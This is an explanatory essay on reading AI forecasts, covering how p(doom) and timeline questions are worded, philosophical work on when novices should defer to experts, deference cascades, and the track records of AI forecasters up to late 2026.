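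A p(doom), someone's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, is usually given without a deadline. Someone who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe in each decade, provided the world has survived so far, sees about a 65% chance over a century, and could report either number as their p(doom). The number also often depends on an unstated condition. For example, two people may agree completely, yet one says 20%, meaning the risk if somebody builds AGI by 2040, while the other says 10% because they see only a 50% chance of that and hardly any risk otherwise.

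The way a survey asks for a probability also affects the answer. In a study published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2023, people who were asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median of 5%. People who were asked for it as "1 in X", with examples such as the odds of a lightning strike, gave a median of 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Most people have no practice in expressing very small probabilities, so the result is better evidence of how they use percentages than of how likely extinction is. It is still a good reason to ignore a poll of p(doom) that doesn't publish its question.

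Hinton has put the chance of disaster at 10–20%, though he told CNN that anyone who gives such figures is "really just making a wild guess". His estimate is too rough for readers to treat a change from 15% to 12% as significant, but it does show that he considers the danger serious and disaster far from certain.

### A checklist

- **What exactly has to happen, and who decides whether it has?** Look for the wording of the question, which is often in an appendix. If the event is a vote or a panel's opinion, the number isn't a direct forecast of AI.
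- **By when?** A probability without a date can't be compared with anything.
- **If what?** Look for "assuming", "conditional on" or "if it occurs", and multiply by the chance of the condition.
- **Mode, median, average or model output?** Compare only like with like, and look for the 10% and 90% dates.
- **Who answered, when, and who didn't?** For a change over time, check that the same people answered the same question.
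- **Do the answers fit together?** A part must be at least as likely as the whole, and a later date at least as likely as an earlier one.

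## Deciding whom to trust and how far to defer

Readers who know exactly what several forecasters predict may still find that the predictions conflict. In August 2026, even Kokotajlo and his colleague Lifland differed by 40 years on the date by which each was 90% sure an automated coder would exist. Few readers can settle such disagreements by building their own forecasting model. Most will rely on some *deference*, which means adopting another person's judgment because of who that person is, without assessing their reasons. They then have to decide whose judgment to adopt and how much weight to give their own.

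### A novice facing two experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), asked how a novice who can't judge a subject could still have good reason to trust one expert over a rival. He listed five kinds of evidence:

1. the experts' arguments, and their answers to each other's objections
2. agreement from other experts
3. appraisals by people who judge expertise, including the bodies that award degrees and prizes
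4. the experts' interests and biases
5. their track records

Experts' arguments are of limited use to a novice, because only another expert can check most of the steps. But a novice can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other never does, which suggests that the first knows more. Goldman warns that speed and polish are poor signs of knowledge. Neil Levy goes further in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), where he expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts can debate too. Written exchanges are therefore a better guide than podcasts.

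Elizabeth Anderson, in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), describes a failure that is easier to spot. Someone who rejects evolution says that there are no fossils linking one species to another. A palaeontologist lists a series of them, from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the other person repeats his claim. A layperson who knows nothing about fossils can see that he hasn't answered. If he had replied that two of the animals were reptiles, he would have been wrong, but a layperson couldn't have faulted him for failing to answer.

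In AI, this test doesn't distinguish between the leading camps, since the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams have answered each other in print. It does count against a commentator who still says AI can only repeat what people have already done and never mentions the Riemann proof.

Appraisals by other experts are easy to look up, but Levy objects that the novice then has to know which appraisers to trust. In AI, these appraisals also measure skill at building the technology rather than at judging its dangers. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks, but they disagree about how dangerous AI is, and the prize gives no reason to prefer either man's view.

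Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Only an expert can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. If someone keeps getting such questions right, a novice can infer that they know something, without learning how they do it. Forecasts about AI are well suited to this test because many concern scores, dates and revenues that anyone can look up later.

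Luck can produce an impressive record too. If 1,000 commentators answer five yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about 31 of them will get all five right. Goldman points out that it is much harder to guess correctly when a question has many possible answers, so a forecaster who predicted a benchmark score to within two points has given better evidence of skill than one who predicted only that the score would rise. A good record of forecasting benchmark scores may not carry over to forecasts about jobs or wars. Experts sometimes can't agree on what happened, as Levy notes of the dispute over whether pandemic lockdowns did more good than harm. Forecasts that specify a precise outcome and a date avoid most of this disagreement.

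### Who counts as an expert on AI's future

A reader has to decide which expertise is relevant before comparing experts. Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) gives the example of someone in the early 1940s asking whether there would soon be explosives vastly more powerful than any that existed. Specialists in explosives would probably have said no, while the physicists working on the atomic bomb would have said yes. Questions about AI's future are at least as hard to assign to one profession.

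| Question | Most relevant skill | What people with that skill may lack |
|---|---|---|
| What can AI systems do now? | Building and testing AI | Knowledge of the jobs AI is supposed to take over |
| When will AI reach a stated milestone? | Forecasting | Technical detail, and news from inside the companies |
| What will happen to jobs and growth? | Economics | A sense of how fast the systems are improving |
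| Could people lose control of AI? | Safety research | Distance from the worry that drew them to the subject |

The last problem is a selection effect. Lewis gives the example of philosophy, where most people are atheists but most philosophers of religion believe in God, perhaps because believers are more likely to choose that speciality. Similarly, people who already fear AI are more likely to go into safety research, and people who expect great things from it are more likely to join an AI company. Some of the agreement within each group may therefore come from views its members held before they became experts.

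Lewis took up the question again in a 2018 public debate with Oliver Habryka, where they disagreed about how far general skill at reasoning can replace knowledge of a subject. Habryka said he would be torn between an average physicist's answer on whether cold fusion was possible and the answer of a superforecaster who had studied the question for a week. Lewis doubted that the skill carries over so widely, since people who are very good at chess aren't necessarily good at Go. But he agreed that a proven record of accuracy should count for more than status.

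Habryka also recalled hearing that Open Philanthropy staff had asked specialists how likely various risks were, and that the specialists answered "high" but couldn't say whether that meant 50% or 70%. A person can know a subject well without being practiced at turning that knowledge into probabilities, so the best source on AI timelines is probably a person or group with both skills.

Lewis admits that people can pick their experts to get the answer they wanted. *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines?*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2026, similarly argues that there is no neutral way to defer. Someone who defers to superforecasters has already decided that calibration matters most, and someone who defers to the heads of AI companies has decided that inside information does. A partial safeguard is to choose the kind of expert, and write down the reason, before looking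 up what any of them believe.

### Anderson's criteria

Anderson wanted to show that someone with a secondary education and access to the web can judge whom to believe on a scientific question. She proposed three assessments:

- **Expertise.** Her scale runs from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, to active researchers and finally the leaders of the field. The weight a person deserves rises steeply towards the top.
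- **Honesty.** Warning signs include conflicts of interest, past fraud, selective use of data, quotations out of context and repeated misrepresentation of opponents.
- **Responsibility to other experts.** Researchers fail this one if they hide their methods, avoid peer review (checking by other specialists before publication), take their case to the press first or go on repeating claims that others have refuted.

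If the trustworthy experts broadly agree, a layperson should accept their view even if a few dissent. Anderson tested the method on climate change and found the evidence she needed within a few clicks of a web search, including a survey of the scientific literature in which 75% of papers accepted that humans were warming the planet, 25% took no position and none rejected it.

Her signs of dishonesty work equally well for AI, because a reader doesn't need to know how a language model works to check whether a chart or quotation has been taken out of context. The scale of expertise is harder to apply, since no established field studies AI's future. Almost everybody would fail the test of peer review, as AI companies announce results on their own websites and many researchers publish before anyone has reviewed their work. A fairer test for AI is whether people publish their methods and correct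 their mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, corrected its error about the 23% chance of rapid progress when readers caught it.

Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgment until experts reach a consensus, and they have not yet reached one on AI's future. The 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI showed that many prominent people shared a worry, but not how many of their colleagues would have refused to sign. Voters and parents have to act in the meantime, so for them suspending judgment can only mean keeping a wide range of possibilities open.

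### Interests on every side

An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to check. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The study doesn't show which reports were wrong, and companies may have funded research on more promising drugs. But the gap is big enough that a reader should want to know who funded a report.

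Nearly everyone who speaks publicly about AI has something to gain or lose:

- **Company leaders** need investors to believe that AI will soon be powerful and profitable, and need customers and governments to believe that it is safe.
- **Employees with shares** gain from the same beliefs. They may know more than any outsider, but they also risk their jobs if they criticise their employer.
- **Safety groups** depend on donors who think the danger is serious, and a group that decided the danger was small would lose its reason to exist. Funders have views of their own, including Open Philanthropy, which paid for the adversarial collaboration on extinction risk.
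- **Public critics** may have built a reputation, a book or a company on the claim that AI is overrated, which makes it expensive for them to change their minds.

University researchers also have interests that could bias them, since many depend on grants and all care about prestige. Levy concludes that a novice can't tell whose interests distort their judgment more. He is probably right that outsiders can't measure the distortion, but a reader can often tell which way an interest pushes someone, and that is enough to make some statements more informative than others.

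Suppose the head of an AI company would call its next model safe 95% of the time if it was safe, and 60% of the time if it wasn't. A reader who was 50% confident that the model is safe should, on hearing the executive call it safe, become only 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60), or about 61%, confident. If the executive instead admits that it isn't safe, the reader's confidence that it is unsafe should rise to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or about 89%. For the same reason, people should take special notice when a safety researcher says that a danger has turned out smaller than feared, or when a critic concedes that AI has done something the critic had called impossible.

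It isn't always clear which statements go against a speaker's interest. A company leader who warns that AI could end civilisation is also telling investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful, and may hope for rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. A warning is more convincing if the speaker gives something up because of it, for example by delaying a profitable release.

Biases that a whole field shares are harder to detect. Goldman mentions research communities that habitually exaggerate their evidence to outsiders to win funding. In such a field, agreement among experts adds little reason to trust them. But experts' interests only justify giving their testimony less weight, not believing the opposite of what they say, as Todd's scoring of company leaders showed.

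### When more experts add more evidence

Suppose that experts on a yes-or-no question are each right 70% of the time, and that a reader with no idea of the answer starts at 50%. If one expert says yes, that multiplies the odds of yes by 70/30, so the reader should move to 70%. If two more experts independently agree, the odds become (70/30)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of about 93%. But if those two merely copied the first, the reader has heard only one opinion and should stay at 70%.

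Goldman proves the general rule. Call the claim H and the experts X and Y. Hearing that both believe H multiplies the odds of H by

P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H) × P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and not H)

where the vertical bar means "given that". The first fraction is the evidence from X alone. If Y believes whatever X believes, both halves of the second fraction are 1, so Y adds nothing. Y doesn't even have to follow X every time. If Y goes along with X 80% of the time whether or not X is right, the second fraction is 0.8/0.8, and Y still adds nothing.

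Most real experts partly copy one another and partly judge for themselves. If the second and third experts each have a 50% chance of copying the first and otherwise judge independently, agreement among all three raises the reader's confidence to about 80%. The reader's initial confidence also matters. A reader who began at 10% would reach only about 59% even if three fully independent experts agreed.

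A few experts who reached their views independently can outweigh a larger group that didn't. If five experts say yes because four of them follow the fifth, and two others separately say no, the reader should be 70% confident that the answer is no. This is why Goldman wouldn't tell a novice to side with creationists even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists.

Experts can be independent by having separate evidence, such as their own experiment, or by looking hard for a flaw in a colleague's reasons and finding none. Levy objects that scientists have to rely on one another all the time, and that only insiders can tell how much reliance is too much. A lay reader can at least check whether two groups used the same data. In November 2026, for example, the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier, relying partly on METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing. Someone who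 had already taken that estimate into account shouldn't count the new dates as wholly separate evidence.

The problem may be widespread. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a forum post from October 2022, suggested that only a small fraction of the people who quoted timelines had worked out a view of their own, and that the rest might all be relying on the same ten or so people. This was a suspicion without measurements to support it, but it was plausible in a small community whose members read the same reports.

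The philosopher David Coady argued in 2006 that Goldman's principle about non-independent experts isn't true in general. He said that Goldman's proof depends on an unjustified assumption, that Goldman's examples of gurus and rumours are unconvincing, and that siding with the majority of experts is more defensible than Goldman allows.

Someone who follows an expert without studying the question can still add evidence by choosing well whom to follow. Suppose a reader thinks an expert is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or poor (right 50% of the time), which averages out at 70%. A colleague would follow a good expert 60% of the time and a poor one 20% of the time. If the colleague follows this expert, the chance that the expert is good rises to 75%, and the chance that the expert's answer is right rises to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5, or 80%.

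This is consistent with Goldman's formula, because such a colleague is more likely to agree with the expert when the expert is right. But it shows that copying an expert isn't enough reason to dismiss someone's agreement. The weight of that agreement depends on whether they could tell good experts from bad ones, and whether they would have stopped following the expert if the expert had started making mistakes. Followers who chose their expert for fame or a congenial message still add no evidence.

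### The case for deferring almost completely

Lewis argues that in nearly every case people should believe what those best placed to judge believe on balance. People should give their own conviction no more weight than that of one other person who is as well placed as they are.

Lewis's main argument is about two people, Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees. They have shared all their reasons, but Adam is still 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice only 40%. An outsider who knows nothing about trees should say 60%, since he has no reason to favour either. Over thousands of such trees, he would do better this way than by always siding with one. Lewis says that Adam and Beatrice should therefore say 60% too. If Adam went a little higher because of the shape of the leaves, he would be counting them twice, since they are already the reason for his 80%.

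The benefit of averaging grows with the number of people. If their errors are independent and don't lean in any one direction, the average of 10 guesses will typically be about a third as far from the truth as a single guess, and the average of 100 about a tenth. When the other person knows far more, the novice should adopt that person's view instead of averaging the two.

Lewis answers readers who think they have found an exception. Someone who says the experts are biased has to explain why they themselves are any better. Someone who thinks an argument from an introductory course refutes the experts should assume that the experts know it too. Anyone with new evidence can show it to the experts and see whether they change their minds. He grants that some people who defy expert opinion are right more often than chance, but says that even they are usually wrong.

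Lewis's rule for divided experts is to have little confidence in any answer. On AI, this rules out both certainty that AGI will arrive in 2027 and certainty that it never will, which is useful even though it doesn't give a date. His argument is weaker on which experts to count. He concedes that weighing different groups, and correcting for who joined them and who copied whom, starts to look like the independent reasoning he wants people to avoid. He also admits that most philosophers who study disagreement reject views like his, so he has to make an exception to his own rule to avoid deferring to them.

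### The case for doing some of the thinking

Habryka accepted much of this in principle, but thought that how far to defer should depend on whether a field has methods that are known to work. Mathematics has them, so he and Lewis would both dismiss an amateur who claimed to have disproved the continuum hypothesis, a famous statement about the sizes of infinite sets. Whether Iraq had chemical weapons was a different kind of question, because he knew of no large group of experts who reliably got such questions right. If someone he barely knew had read up on it and disagreed with the CIA, he might have given that person a 20% or 30% chance of being right.

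Habryka also gives extra weight to people whose reasoning he can see. Lewis replied that a stranger's two hours of online searching should hardly change anyone's mind, and that doing the search yourself doesn't make it worth more. He also wanted to see track records as evidence that Habryka's friends were better judges than the professors.

Long-range AI forecasts are more like the question about Iraq than like mathematics, since nobody has a record of correctly dating the arrival of a technology on this scale. That weakens the case for adopting any one expert's estimate, but it doesn't make a lay reader's own estimate any better. Habryka's strongest point is that if everybody forms beliefs by watching everybody else, a mistake can spread through the whole group, as in a market panic.

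The LessWrong essay recommends "mindful" deference, which means choosing sources with care and learning why they believe what they do. This is a compromise between deferring blindly and ignoring every existing forecast to derive one's own dates from scratch. The essay's writer had half-jokingly considered rolling a die to choose a forecaster and planning a career around the result, reasoning that all the candidates were smarter and had thought about the question for longer. The writer came to see this as a way to avoid forming a view while seeming to do something serious.

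*Dangers of deference*, a 2022 forum post, gives one practical reason for this. People who borrow an opinion don't get the detail that produced it, so they can't update it correctly when new evidence arrives. Suppose someone adopted Kokotajlo's November 2027 date for an automated coder without knowing his reasons. When METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, that person could only wait for Kokotajlo's next announcement. Someone who knew that his forecast depends on AI speeding up AI research could have seen immediately that the date should probably move earlier.

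### Should novices judge expert disputes at all?

Levy thinks that Goldman and Anderson both ask too much of novices. Philosophers call it *epistemic trespassing* when scientists confidently settle questions in someone else's field, and the results are usually unreliable. A novice who decides which of two rival experts is right does much the same thing with even less knowledge. The novice would need the expertise they lack to judge whether an agreement is independent, a conflict of interest is serious, or a track record is relevant.

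He accepts that people use these tests, but says they use them to extend the trust they already have. A reader of the *New York Times* and a viewer of Fox News both respond sensibly to an expert's job title and rely on their outlet to have chosen the expert well, so checking credentials more diligently won't make them agree. He advises people to "trust well", but admits this may not be very useful advice. He would rather see society make reliable sources easier to recognise, as trade associations and regulation did for sellers when buyers no longer knew them personally.

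Levy is convincing about old, bitter disputes such as climate change, where people took sides long ago and some participants try to mislead others. He says that if a test could settle such a dispute, people would already have used it. His argument applies less well to AI, because many people have not yet taken a side. Forecasts about AI also come due every few months, so readers keep getting evidence that nobody had when they first chose whom to trust.

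Levy's argument also concerns deciding which side is right, which a lay reader seldom has to do. Giving each camp some weight takes less expertise. Levy allows in a footnote that judging between rival answers may be easier than working one out from scratch, because the novice can build on whatever the rivals agree about. For AI, the joint statement by members of the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* camps provides such points of agreement.

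### How deference goes round in circles

Deference becomes circular when people adjust their estimates towards one another's published estimates. Suppose one forecaster says 80%, another says 40%, and each moves a quarter of the way towards the other every month. After three months they are at 62.5% and 57.5%. A newcomer sees two forecasters who nearly agree, although neither has learned anything new about AI.

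Lewis shows how the same habit distorts an average. Adam publishes 80%. Beatrice privately thinks 40%, averages that with Adam's number and publishes 60%. Charlie also privately thinks 40%, averages that with the two published numbers and gets 60%. This is higher than the 53% average of their three private views because Adam's opinion reached Charlie twice, once directly and once through Beatrice.

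The error grows as more people join. If seven more people privately think 40% and each follows Charlie's procedure, all seven will publish 60%. The public record will then show one person at 80% and nine at 60%, although nine of the ten privately think 40% and the average private view is 44%. This error arises even though everyone has been honest and done the arithmetic correctly.

Lewis's remedy is to distinguish a person's credence "by my lights", before deferring to anyone, from their credence "all things considered", after taking other people's views into account. They should use the second for their own decisions, but the first is usually more helpful to publish because other people can average it without counting anyone's view twice.

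Some AI forecasters report the view they held before deferring to others. One commenter on Ord's *Broad timelines* (2026), an essay about uncertainty over when advanced AI will arrive, gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. In a footnote, the commenter explained that these numbers were closer to their view before deferring, which they gave "to avoid deference cascades", and that deferring would make the range a bit wider and the median later. They added that the two views are hard to separate completely, since even their view before deferring came from talking to many people.

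Lay readers should therefore check whether a published estimate already accounts for other people's views. Estimates that don't are useful for averaging, but a reader who adopts just one of them unchanged may end up more confident than the person who published it.

### Choosing how far to defer

How far to defer depends on the state of the evidence and on what the reader already knows:

- **Defer almost completely when experts agree, reached their answers separately and use methods that have worked before.** A proof that a computer has checked qualifies, and so does a fact about today's AI that several independent testers have confirmed.
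- **When well-placed experts disagree and nothing much separates them, don't pick a winner.** A reader who gives equal weight to forecasts of 60%, 20% and 10% should say 30%. It is reasonable to give more weight to a forecaster with a better record on similar questions, or less to one who mostly repeats another.
- **Rely more on your own judgment where you have knowledge the experts lack, such as knowledge of your own job.** Experts also have no special authority over values, such as how much risk is worth taking for faster medical progress.
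- **Study the arguments when a big decision depends on the answer.** *Tools for deferring gracefully*, a forum post from November 2025, advises people to respect the costs of investigating for themselves. Somebody who is merely curious can borrow a forecast, but somebody about to change careers because of one should find out what it depends on and what would change it.

In conversation, it helps to say where an estimate came from. A listener who hears "I'd have guessed 10%, but the forecasters I trust say about 30%, so I use 25%" can count the 10% as one new opinion and go directly to the forecasters for the rest.

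## What past AI forecasts got right and wrong

A track record may be the best evidence a novice has about rival experts, and by late 2026 many AI forecasters had one. Most had underestimated how well AI would do on tests of its abilities, but their forecasts of its effects on jobs, politics and public opinion had mostly been about right or too high.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on particular threats, and they had incentives to forecast accurately and to persuade one another. They answered 172 questions on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute later scored the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and published the results as *What did forecasters get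 right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering in their own field. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose score would have ranked at about the third percentile among the participants. But the experts did better than the superforecasters on the AI questions. The table shows the chance each group gave to four results that AI systems later achieved.

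| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The experts were also wrong, but by less. On the Olympiad question, their forecast of 8.6% earns a Brier score of 0.84 (lower is better), compared with 0.95 for a forecast of 2.3% and 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

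These forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on the first and less accurate on the second. Their better AI scores may therefore partly reflect optimism about their own subject, as well as knowledge of it.

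The typical participant also failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. A lay reader who extends a recent trend therefore starts with a respectable forecast.

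### A year ahead, by people who follow AI

Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest invited its readers and followers to forecast AI's progress over the coming year, and 421 people took part. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience of AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, which made the group much more bullish than AI researchers in general. Epoch AI compared the participants' median forecasts for five benchmarks with the best scores at the end of 2025.

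| Benchmark | Score when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, first version (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |

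The figures in brackets include results from OpenAI's o3, which the organisers added after the survey opened. A forecast of 40% on FrontierMath was bold when the best score was 2%, but less so for anyone who knew about the 24% score.

Two of the five medians were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The worst miss was on Cybench, where some people based their forecasts on the plausible idea that companies would hesitate to publish scores suggesting that their models could hack.

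The forecasters did worse on questions about risk. OpenAI then rated its models' dangerous abilities as low, medium, high or critical, and the survey's organisers asked whether each rating would rise. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The Brier score for those medians is (0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3, or 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% each time. (A fourth question, on persuasion, has no answer because OpenAI dropped the category.)

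Forecasters' error on weapons was mainly about biology. They hadn't expected AI to give meaningful help to novices with basic training so soon, and that was enough for OpenAI's "high" rating. Many had also argued that AI would struggle to invent truly new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right about that.

The forecasters' biggest miss was on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that used OpenAI's revenue from August. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's starting figure, and the same multiple of $6.4 billion would have been about $22 billion. The outdated starting figure therefore explains roughly 40% of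 the gap, and the rest is growth that hardly anyone foresaw.

By contrast, forecasters overestimated how much public concern would grow. The median forecaster expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, up from about 0.4%, but only around 0.6% did. Some who forecast much higher figures had expected job losses and safety fears to alarm the public during 2025, which mostly didn't happen.

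### The LEAP panel and Todd's scoring

The AI Digest's volunteers were enthusiasts, so their nearly correct benchmark forecasts show what people who follow AI closely can do. LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel, is a better guide to what experts, superforecasters and the public expect. Todd joined it in August 2025 and later compared many of its forecasts, including his own, with what happened. The table combines his results with the institute's.

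| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd 32%, most panellists lower | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competition programming), end of 2026 | Todd 23%, well above the average in all three groups | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
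| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most panellists about 4% | 5.7% |

Forecasts of AI's time horizon show how quickly a forecast can go out of date. The time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. The panellists gave their forecasts in spring 2026. When the survey opened, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the panellists expected it to roughly double by the end of the year, but it doubled before the survey closed.

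Respondents to the same survey forecast when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. In November, METR found that the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and success falls with task length as steeply as it did for GPT-5, the 80% horizon is already about seven hours. This is a rough inference from an older model, but it suggests the experts' date was years too late.

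The revenue forecasts were off by much less than the benchmark forecasts, and the $100 billion figure combines two companies that count sales through partners differently. Superforecasters still underestimated revenue, since their forecasts were for a date five months after that figure.

Todd's own record was better than most, but he also tended to underestimate progress. In March 2025, he published rough figures for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if trends continued. By his count, about three were on track and three or four were too slow. Of the five formal LEAP forecasts he reviewed, three were within the range he had given and two were much too slow. His median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may have been too high. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss and had argued in 2025 that AGI might come by 2030, so he has some interest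 in concluding that people underestimate AI. But the numbers are easy to check, and he includes himself among those who got it wrong.

He and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. They deserve less credit for this than it might seem, because national output and employment rarely jump within 18 months for any reason. Someone who knew nothing about AI could have made the same forecast by assuming no change.

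### Mathematics

Almost everyone underestimated how quickly AI would advance in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem on the scale of a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054. AI solved the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, in September 2026. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems, and in November it proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize Problem.

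With a median date of 2054, the researchers could still have thought 2026 was possible. Someone who spread a 50% chance evenly over the 30 years from the end of 2024 would have given about 3% to the first two years. Researchers are also known to answer such surveys inconsistently, and many may have given the question little thought. These points make the forecast look only slightly better, because an event with a 3% chance is still a large surprise.

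Todd had estimated a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by December 2027. He expected a wide gap between hard problems whose answers people already know, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. Forecasting specialists did little better, even with far less time to go. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict it, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

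### Scenarios written in advance

A scenario has to get many things right together, whereas each survey forecast covers a single number. Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. He cites its authors' own assessment, from August 2026, that events were moving 70–90% as fast as it described. At that rate, the world covered about 13 to 16 months of the scenario in the 18 months after publication, so events were two to five months behind. The scenario underestimated revenue, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

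The scenario was less accurate about politics. In it, China brings its AI laboratories and computing power under central control by mid-2026. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) points out that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were still competing with one another in December 2026.

Nardo sees the same pattern in *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, before he worked on *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo correctly described text predictors turning into chatbots, then into models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and then into agents that carry out tasks. His estimate of the size of the largest training run in 2024 was also close. But he expected a flood of AI propaganda, an internet split into separate ideological worlds, and AI that talks people out of their political views. He has since said that he basically missed on propaganda and was "probably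 just wrong" about persuasion.

Nardo's explanation is that forecasters can extrapolate trends in technical progress, but have no such trends for predicting how voters will react to an AI disaster or whether the United States and China will negotiate. Two scenarios with overlapping authors are a small sample, but the AI Digest's forecasters were a different group, and they also predicted benchmarks better than public opinion.

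### Why a list of famous predictions looks so different

A reader who had seen only the AI Forecast Ledger would conclude that people exaggerate AI's progress. As of 4 September 2026, its anonymous compilers had settled five of the 11 predictions they were following, and four had failed:

- Geoffrey Hinton's, that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021
- Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
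- Elon Musk's, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman's, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky correctly bet that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave the same event a 2.3% chance, so their forecast counts as a bad failure.

The two scorecards can both be right because they sample different people. The Ledger collects the "loudest" predictions, which usually get attention by being extreme. Suppose 100 people forecast when a milestone will arrive. Their median is 2035, but newspapers quote the five who say 2025, and the milestone arrives in 2029. The group's median forecast was six years too late, while the forecasts in the headlines were four years too early.

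The forecasts are also about different things. The Ledger's successful prediction was about a test, while at least two of its failures were about changes in work. Hinton said in 2016 that AI would "do better than radiologists" within five years, and that people should therefore stop training radiologists. The Ledger judged this by the number of American radiologists, which rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. That rise refutes the advice about training, but the number of radiologists doesn't show whether AI reads scans better than they do.

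Some predictions failed only on timing. AI did not write 90% of code by 2025, but it now writes nearly all the code for many teams. The Ledger grades predictions as pass or fail, so one that came true a year late counts the same as one that was entirely wrong, though the difference may matter to a reader choosing a career.

Deadlines can bias a scorecard in either direction. Among bold predictions, those with the shortest deadlines come due first and are the most likely to fail. The Ledger rates three of its six unsettled predictions as on track, including the prediction that by 2029 AI would pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass for a human in conversation.

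Lists of forecasts that AI has "already beaten" have the opposite bias. A forecast that something will happen by the end of 2030 can come true in 2026, but it can't fail until 2030 is over. Suppose forecasters give each of 100 milestones a 50% chance of happening by then, and 15 happen by the end of 2026. Counting only the settled questions gives 15 successes and no failures, which makes the forecasters look far too cautious, even if exactly 50 milestones happen by the deadline.

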